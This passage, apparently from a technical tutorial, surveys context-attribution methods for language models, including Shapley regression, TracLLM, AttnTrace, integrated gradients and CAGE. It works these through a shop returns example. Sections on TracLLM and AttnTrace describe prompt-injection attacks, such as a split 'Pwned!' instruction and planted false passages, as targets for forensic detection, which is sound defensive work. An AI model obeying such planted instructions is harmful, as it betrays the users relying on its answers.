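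In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k × log(d), where k is the number of segments that matter and d is the total number of segments. Going from 98 sentences to 980 would raise log(d) by only about half, while leave-one-out would need ten times as many runs. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, attribution with 32 runs still takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, though the runs can be done in parallel. The same runs can be used for every statement in the response, so scoring a second sentence takes very little extra compute.

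ContextCite gives every random combination equal weight in the fit. Kernel SHAP, a method by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, uses different weights so that the same kind of regression estimates Shapley values. A combination of s out of d segments gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments. With ten segments, a combination of one gets 70 times the weight of a combination of five.

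### When a linear formula fails

A linear formula gives each segment the same effect whatever else is in the prompt, so it predicts poorly when segments are redundant. In the returns example, an ordinary linear fit to the eight gains, with no penalty, produces weights of 13, 17 and 12 and a constant of 3. The weights equal the Shapley values here because the example has no interaction beyond pairs. But the formula predicts a gain of 3 + 17 + 12 = 32 for the passage and history together, when the actual gain is 26. It also predicts a loss of 12 when the history alone is removed from the full prompt, which is three times the actual loss.

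More copies make the problem worse. Suppose five passages contain the same fact, and the answer becomes improbable only when all five are gone. If each passage has a 50% chance of removal, all five are removed in one of 32 shortened prompts on average. A set of 32 may easily contain no such prompt, and the fit then can't show that the passages matter. Even a fit to every combination would give each copy one sixteenth of the full effect, while the Shapley value would give it one fifth.

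Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognize this limitation and suggest setting aside a few random removals to test the formula's predictions. They also point out that removing one sentence can change the meaning of another. In their example, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. "He" refers to Charlie, but would refer to John if the sentence about Charlie were removed. Removing whole paragraphs instead of single sentences would reduce this problem.

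### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu and colleagues keep the leave-one-out score and reduce the cost of computing it. Their system, AttriBoT, combines several savings.

One way to speed this up is to avoid repeating work. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the shop's prompt has the instructions first, then the passage and then the history, a run without the history can reuse the stored results for the first two, while a run without the instructions can reuse almost nothing. With many segments, this saves about half of the computation in theory, and Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times. The scores stay the same apart from small rounding differences.

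AttriBoT can also score paragraphs before sentences. For a document of 100 sentences in 20 equal paragraphs, scoring each sentence directly requires 100 runs on 99 sentences each, or 9,900 sentences in total. Removing each paragraph in turn takes 20 runs on 95 sentences each, or 1,900. If the investigator then keeps only the four highest-scoring paragraphs in the prompt and removes each of their 20 sentences in turn, this adds 20 runs on 19 sentences each, or 380. The total is 2,280 sentences, less than a quarter of 9,900. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also work from large units to small ones, but they adapt regression and Shapley methods instead of leave-one-out.

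The shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between paragraph scores and these sums was 0.97 in tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Redundancy can still break the assumption, as it does for the passage and history, which have leave-one-out scores of 10 and 4 but a joint effect of 32. Similarly, a paragraph that states a fact in two sentences would score highly, but neither sentence would when AttriBoT tested them one by one.

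Using a smaller model reduces computation the most. AttriBoT gives the large model's response to a smaller model from the same family and measures how the smaller model's probabilities for that response change when segments are removed. On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. A more careful version uses the small model only to discard unimportant segments and scores the rest with the large model. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten segments, they included 85% of those that had unusually high scores in the large model.

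Combining these methods made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, with some loss of accuracy. Attribution then took about one thirtieth of the time it took to generate the response. But AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so even a perfect approximation would give low scores to redundant segments.

### Searching in groups

TracLLM addresses the narrower task of finding the K segments that contributed most. Wang and colleagues designed it partly to investigate attacks in which someone hides malicious text in a long document. TracLLM divides the segments into more than K groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each of them in half. It repeats the scoring, selection and splitting until every remaining group is a single segment.

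With 200 segments and K set to 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It then scores at most ten groups in each of five further rounds, for a total of about 58 runs if each round uses one random order. Estimating Shapley values for all 200 segments individually would take about 200 runs per order. The search saves fewer runs when K is large, and the investigator has to choose K before knowing how many segments matter.

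Scoring the groups with Shapley values helps when the output depends jointly on two distant segments. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which one sentence gives Bob's favorite phrase as "Pwned!" and another tells the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. Neither sentence is enough alone, but each sharply raises the probability of the output when the other is present, so the search can keep both groups after the first round. Wang and colleagues also prove that the search finds all the responsible segments in two idealized cases, one where the output requires every one of them and one where any one is enough. The proof requires K to be at least the number of responsible segments.

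TracLLM makes two additions that improve the search but make the scores unsuitable for calculating shares. It averages only the largest increases for each segment, for example the top 20%, because the others may come from orders in which the segment's partner was missing. It can also run several scoring methods and keep each segment's highest score. If the returns example used only the largest increase for each segment, the scores would be 16, 28 and 22, which add up to 66, more than the total gain of 42.

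Wang and colleagues reported how long each method took with Llama-3.1-8B on documents divided into passages of 100 words. The MuSiQue documents averaged about 11,200 words and the NarrativeQA documents about 18,400:

| Method | MuSiQue, seconds | NarrativeQA, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Segment alone | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 192 | 464 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 456 | 1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 411 | 648 |
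| TracLLM | 404 | 645 |

The segment-alone and leave-one-out scores need almost the same number of runs, but leave-one-out took 46 times as long on MuSiQue because each of its prompts contained nearly the whole document. The number of runs is therefore a poor guide to running time when prompts differ in length. The last three methods took similar times partly because the researchers chose the number of orders and removals to bring the times close to TracLLM's. ContextCite's default is 64 removals, which would take roughly an eighth of the time shown.

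TracLLM can also work with commercial models whose providers don't reveal probabilities. The investigator has the model write a new response to each shortened prompt and measures how many word sequences the new response shares with the original response. This measure compares the responses' wording, not their meaning.

### Choosing the next removal from earlier results

Removing segments at random uses many runs on combinations that provide little information. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* uses the results so far to choose each combination. The name refers to a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays between trying new slot machines with unknown payouts and returning to those that have paid well.

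The method, CAMAB, starts by estimating every segment's weight as zero, with a wide range of uncertainty. In each round, it draws a random weight for each segment from this range and builds a prompt from the segments whose draws are positive. It runs the model, records the target's average log-probability per token, and updates the estimates. A segment that seems helpful usually stays in the prompt, while an uncertain one is included only in some rounds. After a fixed number of rounds, the estimated weights are the scores.

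The researchers tested CAMAB with 20 to 100 runs and found that it could match other methods with up to 30% fewer runs. On HotpotQA, its results barely improved after 60 runs. With 100 runs, CAMAB took 33.9 seconds per question and Kernel SHAP took 36.9, because CAMAB's prompts were slightly shorter. Reducing the number of runs matters most when each run takes a lot of compute. The researchers acknowledge that the search can settle on a poor answer if it explores too little, and that broader sampling may do better when many runs are possible.

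CAMAB also assumes that segments have separate, additive effects, so redundancy remains a problem. The researchers argue that a matrix the method maintains captures interactions implicitly, and in one example it linked two segments on the same subject with a correlation of 0.18. However, the method updates this matrix using only the combinations it has tried, so the model's responses affect the matrix only by influencing which combinations come next. A correlation in the matrix is therefore a reason to test the two segments together, which takes only a few more runs.

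### Searching for a combination

Ranking segments by their individual scores can select the wrong group. Suppose an investigator wants the two segments whose joint removal would most lower the log-probability of the shop's reply. The instructions and the passage have the highest leave-one-out scores, and removing both lowers the log-probability by 42 − 20 = 22, but removing the passage and the history lowers it by 32.

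Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *JoPA*, search for such combinations directly. They treat an explanation as a choice of which parts of the prompt to mask and look for the choice that best accounts for the complete response. Testing every choice is impractical unless the prompt is very short, since there are more than two million ways to choose five words from 50. An earlier version of the work, *XPrompt* (2024), describes a search that tries promising masks at random, guided by gradients. A gradient shows how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in each part of the input.

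This approach suits redundant text because it can reveal that two copies have to be removed together. However, it identifies a set of influential words without showing how much influence each one has. An investigator who needs shares could use the search to find the important parts and then test every combination of those few.

### Token-level scores without removing text from the model's prompt

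*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for individual tokens, but it replaces the language model with a much simpler predictor to do so. The method stores each token in the supplied text with a numerical representation of the words before it in the sentence. To explain a token in the response, it represents the words before that token in the same way and finds the most similar stored entries. The predictor succeeds if a weighted vote among these entries favors the token that the language model wrote. A stored token's Shapley value is its average effect on whether the prediction succeeds.

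This kind of predictor allows a fast, exact solution. Computation grows linearly with the number of tokens if the predictor uses only the nearest entry, as in the experiments, and quadratically if it uses more. The stored data took about 100 kilobytes per example on a set of questions about Wikipedia pages. An investigator can sum token scores to score a sentence or a segment.

The scores are exact for the simple predictor, which may not depend on the same text as the language model. With this predictor, a stored token can have a positive score only if it is identical to the response token. For "30" in the shop's reply, the copies of "30" in the passage and the history could share the credit equally if they were the two nearest entries. The instruction to write formally couldn't get credit for a formal word that it doesn't contain. TokenShapley is therefore useful for tracing names and numbers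 to matching text, but it is a weak basis for comparing the influence of a retrieved passage with that of the instructions.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the language model's own probabilities. Instead of deleting a token, they average over everything that could have stood in its place. If R is the response and t is a possible token at the chosen position, the score is:

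score = log { P(R | prompt) / Σ [P(R | prompt with t) × P(t | rest of the prompt)] }

The sum covers the model's entire vocabulary. The last term depends on the words both before and after the gap, but a language model normally predicts a token only from the words before it. The researchers therefore calculate this term with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of t given the earlier words by the probability of the later words once t is in place, then scale the results to add up to 1.

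Suppose we want to measure the influence of the token "30" in the policy. Given the rest of the prompt, the model assigns "30" a probability of 0.6 and other numbers a total of 0.4. The reply's "30 days" has a probability of 0.9 if the policy contains "30" and 0.1 if it contains another number. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the score is log(0.9 / 0.58) = 0.44. Every prompt in this calculation contains a complete sentence, whereas deleting the number would leave "within days of delivery".

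The method still gives low scores to redundant information. If the history repeats the 30-day rule, the model can infer the missing number with near certainty. If it assigns "30" a probability of 0.98, the average rises to 0.884 and the score falls to 0.02. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the token has no effect on the response or that the rest of the prompt already implies it.

A negative score means that the response would have been more probable, on average, with other tokens in that position. In a prompt for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Shilpika and colleagues found a negative score for part of the word "Passage", which introduced a short text about the Cassini space probe. The model had given a muddled response to a question about the launch date. One of the likely alternatives for that part of the word was an ending that matches "Sentence", and when the researchers changed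 "Passage" to "Sentence", the model clearly answered 1997. This is a single case, but it shows how people can use a score to find a specific revision to a prompt.

Averaging over a whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, because it requires evaluating every possible token at every scored position. The researchers tested eight models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters on only seven short prompts, and they measured the total computation in GPU hours. They suggest limiting the sum to the most probable replacements. The equivalent calculation for a 600-token passage would average over every possible text of that length, so it would be feasible only if approximated with a sample of plausible alternatives.

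## Measuring influence with gradients and attention

Removal methods run the model again for every altered prompt. Someone with access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can instead use internal calculations from the original prompt, such as gradients and attention weights. Attention weights show how heavily the model weighted each earlier token while processing the response. Either method can score every token in a long prompt at once, but neither directly measures how the response would change if a segment were removed.

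### Gradient times input

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a list of numbers. For each number, the gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability would change if that number increased slightly. Calculating the gradient for the whole prompt takes one ordinary run of the model, called a forward pass, and then one backward pass from the output to the input.

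Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products:

score of a token = Σ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Here F is the target's log-probability, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers in the token's embedding. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this kind of score as an estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. If F is 3x and x is 2, the gradient is 3 and the score is 6, which is how much F would fall if x were set to zero. The estimate is exact because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a language model the gradient varies, but the score uses only the gradient at the full prompt.

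Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show how this can fail, using a small network that computes the function:

f(x, y) = min(1, x + y)

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so a slight change to either doesn't change the output. Both gradients are zero, and so are both scores, even though the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0. Removing one input doesn't reveal its influence either, because the other input alone keeps the output at 1.

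The repeated 30-day rule in the shop's prompt is a similar case, because slightly changing either copy makes little difference. Gradient times input therefore tends to give redundant segments low scores, as leave-one-out does.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, address this problem by averaging the gradient over a range of inputs. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. The score of input i is:

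integrated gradient of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered. The integral is the average slope along the line. The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in the output between the baseline and the actual input.

For min(1, x + y), suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 1). A fraction α of the way between them, x and y both equal α, so the output is min(1, 2α). Raising either x or y raises the output at a rate of 1 up to the halfway point and a rate of 0 after it. The average rate is therefore ½, and since x and y each move a distance of 1, each gets a score of ½. The scores add up to 1, which is the full change in the output.

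The function x × y shows the opposite case, in which both inputs are necessary:

| Score at (1, 1) | min(1, x + y): either enough | x × y: both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

In these two cases, gradient times input gives the same scores as leave-one-out, and integrated gradients give the same scores as the Shapley value. Integrated gradients therefore restore the credit that redundant segments lose under gradient times input, but like the Shapley value, they have the drawback of giving the same scores in both cases.

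Integrated gradients don't always match the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x, y) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients assign it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. The researchers say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

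Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a simple check on whether there are enough points. With only five points in the first example, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slope is 1 at two of them, so each input gets 0.4. The total of 0.8 shows that the calculation needs more points. With a single point at the actual input and a baseline of zero, the method reduces to gradient times input, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out.

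### Choosing a baseline for text

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit for a word that carries no information. But no actual word has this embedding, and most points on the line don't correspond to words either. The model may behave differently there than on real text, as it can when a removal leaves an unnatural prompt.

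The baseline can erase only part of the prompt. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied how systems use the words of a question about an image, a table or a passage. Their baseline replaced the question with padding and left the other material unchanged. For the shop, an equivalent baseline keeps the customer's question and the role markers and sets the embeddings of the three scored segments to zero. The token scores then add up to the gain from those segments, and the investigator can add them within each segment. The total would not be exactly the 42 of the earlier example, because zeroing 2,220 tokens is different from removing them.

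Mudrakarta and colleagues left out cases in which the system gave the same answer to an empty question, because the scores are uninformative in those cases. Such cases were common in one image question-answering system, which kept about 44% of its original accuracy when every question was empty. Similarly, if the shop's model already gives "30 days" a high probability from in-weight knowledge, integrated gradients divide only a small gain among the parts of the prompt. The report should state the log-probability at the baseline so that readers can see how much the shares cover.

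### Finite changes in a single backward pass

Integrated gradients require a forward and a backward pass at every point on the line. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, uses a single backward pass after the prediction. At each step in the network's calculation, it divides the total change in that step's output by the total change in its input to get an average slope. In the first example, x + y rises from 0 to 2 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is ½ and each input gets ½.

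Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that produce identical outputs for every input, because the method depends on how each network arranges its calculation. This is a disadvantage for measuring how the output depends on the prompt, since that dependence is the same in both networks.

Despite the objection, recent work still uses the approach because it is fast. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses average slopes to score each token for or against a fixed response. In tests of finding a planted fact in a long text, its recall (the proportion of relevant tokens found) was 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points higher than that of an earlier method, FlashTrace. Tan and colleagues used a related technique for their contrastive scores. They changed the rules of the backward pass to make the results of gradient times input more stable,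 and the technique still needs only one forward and one backward pass per target.

### What an attention weight is

Most language models are transformers, which hold a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and update it in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. To do this, a head compares the current token's vector with the vector of every token so far and gives each a relevance score β. It then converts these scores into attention weights:

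weight of token j = e^βⱼ / Σ e^βᵢ

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's value vector, a transformed version of the token's vector, by the token's weight and adds the results.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 attention weights for each pair of a prompt token and a response token. The simplest summary averages them all. If L is the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer and T the number of tokens in the response, the formula is:

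attention to token i = [1 / (L × H × T)] × Σ (weights on i from every response token, in every head and layer)

The investigator can score a segment by adding up or averaging the results for its tokens, and the choice matters when segments differ in length. The calculation takes very little time because the model produces the attention weights anyway.

### Why a raw total misleads

In many heads, certain tokens receive a large weight regardless of their content. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and the excess usually goes to the first token. *Surgery* (2026) notes that these attention sinks occur in both small and large models and that their strength varies from head to head. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink, while the first head of layer 1 has a weak one.

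Attention on the first token can be large enough to determine the shares. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe a design change that cut this attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with the higher figure, an investigator who counts the first token as part of the instructions would give them nearly half of the total attention before counting any attention to their content.

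Leaving out the first token helps, but it isn't the only sink. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *AttnTrace* that attention within a passage tends to gather on a few tokens, such as periods. They suspect the model uses these tokens to collect information about the surrounding sentence. If so, excluding every sink would remove useful evidence along with the distortion.

An attention weight also doesn't show how much information a token passes on. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) explains that a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value vector. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. The first contributes a vector of length 0.06 and the second a vector of length 0.2, so the second token contributes more than three times as much with one sixth of the attention. Later layers may or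 may not use that contribution.

Attention also spreads when several tokens carry the same information. Suppose "30" appears once in the prompt, with e^β equal to 9, and the e^β terms for all the other tokens add up to 1. The weight on "30" is 9/10, or 90%. If the history contains a second copy with the same relevance score, each copy gets 9/19, or 47%. The effect is less severe than with leave-one-out, where both copies can score near zero, but a segment can still appear less important because another repeats it.

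Finally, attention helps the model produce probabilities for all possible next tokens, including those it doesn't choose. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". The model probably attends to text relevant to both words, even though only one appears in the response. If the shop's prompt also contained an outdated 14-day policy, the model could attend to it while writing "30".

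Despite these problems, attention can still be useful for some models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that average attention identifies influential text well in some models and very poorly in others, including Phi-3.5-mini. An investigator therefore has to test it on the model being studied before relying on it.

### Learning which attention heads to count

In the same study, Cohen-Wang and colleagues look at a model's answer to a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One attention head gave high weights to the distances of the three field goals, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads mixes useful weights with irrelevant ones.

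Their method, AT2, learns how much each head should count. It adds up the attention each head gives to a segment's tokens, averages this over the response, and calculates:

score of segment k = Σ θₕ × attention from the response to k in head h

The sum covers every head in every layer, and θₕ is the learned weight for head h. To find these weights, the researchers took 2,000 prompts and removed random sets of tokens from each 32 times. They recorded how the probability of the original response changed and adjusted the weights until the scores predicted those changes as well as possible. The training took about 64,000 forward passes.

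After training, AT2 can score a new response without any removals. Scoring took less than half as long as one forward pass and about one eighth as long as one backward pass, even when AT2 had to recalculate the attention weights. It often has to, because fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, don't store them. A removal method that uses 32 runs per response would reach 64,000 runs after 2,000 responses, so AT2 saves computation only if the investigator plans to score more than about 2,000 responses.

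The researchers compared AT2 with separate ContextCite-style regressions that used 32 to 256 removals for each response. AT2 was about as accurate as the regressions that used many removals, and it consistently did better than average attention and a simple gradient score. Training AT2 on general instructions worked about as well as training it on the task being tested. The head weights learned from single tokens also worked well for whole sentences.

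AT2 assigns credit to each segment separately, so it doesn't model interactions between segments, such as redundancy. Its training rewards scores that correlate with the effects of removing segments, but correlation ignores scale, so a score can't be converted into a change in probability. AT2 can rank segments and suggest rough shares, but an investigator has to remove some segments to find out how large the effects are.

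### AttnTrace

AttnTrace needs no training and makes two changes to average attention. It scores each text by averaging the attention on only the tokens that receive the most, which keeps a long passage with a few important words from getting a low score. It also repeats the calculation on random selections of the texts and averages the results. If two texts contain the same fact and each selection keeps half of the texts, about half of the selections that include one copy will leave out the other, so the two copies won't split the attention.

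Wang and colleagues tested whether AttnTrace could find text that an attacker had planted to change a model's answer. For MuSiQue, they inserted a malicious instruction five times at random places in a long document. For HotpotQA, they planted five false passages per question in a database and retrieved 50 passages. Each method then picked the five texts that it scored highest. Precision is the proportion of those five that were malicious. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

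| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Precision, HotpotQA | Seconds, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Segment alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Shapley value, estimated | 0.68 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

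AttnTrace was the most accurate method in both tests and was about 17 times as fast as TracLLM on HotpotQA. On the longer MuSiQue documents, it took 21.7 seconds, compared with about 404 seconds for TracLLM.

The test favors methods that handle redundancy well, because each prompt could contain several texts that would produce the attacker's answer on their own. This largely explains why leave-one-out did poorly, and may also have hurt the gradient method. It also explains why scoring each segment alone did so well with so little computation. The results therefore show which methods can find a planted text, not whether AttnTrace would divide influence correctly between, say, formal instructions and a returns policy.

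AT2 did worse than average attention on HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads may differ between tasks, whereas the AT2 researchers found that the learned weights carried over well. The AT2 researchers tested how well the scores predicted the effects of removing parts of the prompt, while Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores located planted text. Anyone who uses AT2 on a new kind of prompt should therefore check its scores against the effects of removing parts of some of those prompts.

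### Influence through words already written

All these methods can underestimate the prompt's influence on words late in a response, as can removal scores that keep the earlier words of the reply fixed. In the shop's reply, they don't count the influence that the returns policy has on "you can still return them" through the earlier words "30 days".

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, present CAGE, a method for recovering this indirect influence that can build on any attribution method. CAGE scores how much each statement in the response depends on every part of the prompt and every earlier statement, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest so that the scores for each statement add up to 1. These scaled scores are the links in a graph that runs from the prompt through the response.

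CAGE passes credit back along the links. If A(t, k) is the direct link from segment k to statement t, the calculation is:

total influence of k on t = A(t, k) + Σ A(t, s) × (total influence of k on s)

The sum covers every statement s that comes before t in the response. For a simple example with invented numbers, leave out the customer's question and treat "30 days" as the only earlier statement:

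| Source | Direct link to "30 days" | Direct link to the conclusion | Total influence on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17 |
| Passage | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52 |
| History | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.31 |
| "30 days" | – | 0.7 | – |

The direct scores make the three segments look equally important to the conclusion. Once the investigator traces the 0.7 for "30 days" back to its sources, the passage accounts for just over half of the influence. The same tracing can extend to earlier turns, since the model also wrote the assistant's replies in them.

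Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods as starting points. In one test, the models solved math problems step by step from prompts that also contained irrelevant sentences. They measured the fraction of relevant prompt sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE increased this fraction in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for example, it rose from 0.26 to 0.44 with removal as the starting point, but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 with integrated gradients.

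This measure assumes that every relevant sentence should get similar credit, which may not be true. Walker and Ewetz also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the response became less probable. On this test, CAGE did better than direct scores in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on the math problems and 11% on two other sets of tasks.

CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the links to each statement so that they add up to 1. Without these steps, some values grew out of control or canceled out. But the scaling makes the graph assign all the credit to text, even if the model relied mostly on in-weight knowledge, and setting negative scores to zero hides any segment that made a statement less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a simplified account of how influence spreads, not as a direct reading of the model's computation.

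Tracing matters most for reasoning models, which can write thousands of words before they answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits equations that predict each reasoning step's log-probability from the prompt and the earlier steps. It reports signs that models draw on their input again in the middle and later stages of reasoning, which would give the prompt a direct influence as well as an indirect one. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, adds up influence along direct and indirect paths of every length. These methods need scores between many pairs of tokens, which usually requires one backward pass for every response token. Tan and colleagues reduce the number of passes by processing several tokens together.

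### Choosing between internal and removal methods

The choice depends mainly on the investigator's access to the model, then on the length of the prompt and the number of segments:

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| No weights or probabilities | Remove segments and compare the new responses |
| Probabilities but no weights | Removal, with regression or a search in groups if there are many segments |
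| Weights, and up to about four segments | Removal, with every combination |
| Weights, a short prompt and many segments | ContextCite, or integrated gradients to score individual tokens |
| Weights, a long prompt and many segments | AttnTrace, followed by removal of the highest-scoring segments |
| Weights, and thousands of similar prompts | AT2, with removal tests on a sample |

An open model can stand in for a closed one here too. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which detects malicious text that causes an AI agent to take an action, uses attention from a separate model when the agent's own model is closed. This takes only one forward pass, but the investigator should still confirm the result by removing text from the closed model's prompt.

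The computation needed for removal is also falling. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once with guaranteed accuracy. If such methods work well in practice, they will make removal more feasible for prompts with many segments.

With only three segments, the shop has little reason to start with an internal method. Testing every combination of segments takes eight forward passes in total, while integrated gradients would take at least 20 forward and 20 backward passes and wouldn't show how the passage and history interact. If the shop wanted to know which of 80 sentences in the history mattered, it could use AttnTrace to find a few candidates and then test every combination of removing them.

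## Comparing segments of different lengths

Attention and gradient methods give each token its own score. To compare the shop's segments, an investigator has to combine 120 scores for the instructions, 600 for the passage and 1,500 for the history into one number per segment. Adding the scores can give a long segment a large share even if each of its scores is close to zero.

For example, suppose the history contained only small talk and a method gave these scores for the words "30 days". Each history token scores 0.002, for a total of 3.0. In the passage, the five tokens that state the 30-day limit score 0.4 each and the rest score zero, for a total of 2.0. Each instruction token scores 0.01, for a total of 1.2. The history would have the largest share, 48%, even though it contains nothing about returns.

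Scores this small may be mostly noise. Attention weights are never negative, so noise in them can't cancel out, and its total grows in proportion to the segment's length. Removal scores avoid this problem because each segment gets a single score, but for a long segment the test is worth repeating with neutral text of the same length in the segment's place.

### Five ways to combine token scores

From the token scores above, five common rules produce very different shares:

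| Rule | Instructions | Passage | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19% | 32% | 48% |
| Sum divided by the square root of length | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Mean per token | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Mean of the top five tokens | 2% | 97% | under 1% |
| Maximum | 2% | 97% | under 1% |

The sum estimates a segment's total influence, but it is biased toward long segments. Cohen-Wang and colleagues summed the absolute gradients of each source's tokens, without correcting for length, to get the simple gradient score they compared with AT2. This bias matters less when the sources are sentences than when one segment is twelve times as long as another.

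The mean per token measures how concentrated the influence is. Walker and Ewetz use it in CAGE, where the link between two sentences is the average over all pairs of tokens with one from each sentence. The mean is biased against segments that contain filler. If the shop added 600 tokens of irrelevant delivery terms to the passage, its mean would halve, even if the passage's effect on the reply stayed the same.

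This dilution can hide the evidence completely. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, finding the training documents from which a model learned a fact. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents were the sources. In one test, each fact had 50 source documents, and half of all the documents were decoys worded like the test questions. A gradient method that averaged over whole documents found 1% of the sources, no better than chance. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%. When they also changed the gradient calculation so that confidently predicted tokens kept their scores, the method found every source.

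The maximum measures the strongest single piece of evidence, so filler doesn't dilute it. *Tokengeist*, for example, scores a turn by its highest-scoring sentence. But a segment with more units has more chances to contain an unusually high score. If one token in 1,000 gets a large score by accident, the chance that a segment contains at least one is 11% for the 120-token instructions and 78% for the 1,500-token history. The maximum also depends only on the top unit, so a segment with ten useful sentences scores no higher than a segment with one.

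Averaging the scores of the top few tokens reduces the effect of a single accidental score. AttnTrace, the attention method of Wang and colleagues, averages the top five by default, or all the tokens if a text has fewer than five. The researchers found that 5 to 10 worked best for locating planted text and that larger numbers gradually reduced accuracy. Such an average still slightly favors long segments, and it undervalues influence spread over many tokens, such as that of an instruction to write formally. The best number of tokens depends on the material. One of Yu and colleagues' own tasks needed more than ten, while on a benchmark by other researchers, keeping only the top ten changed the results by at most six percentage points in either direction.

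Dividing the sum by the square root of the length is a compromise between the sum and the mean, with a statistical argument behind it. Suppose each token's score contains an independent random error of typical size σ that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The errors partly cancel, so the typical error in a sum of N scores is σ√N, and dividing by √N gives every segment the same typical error. The argument fails for attention weights and absolute values, whose errors can't cancel. Their total grows in proportion to N, so after the division it still grows with √N. If the history and the instructions both consisted entirely of such noise, the history would score 3.5 times as high.

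### Which segment leads in the returns example

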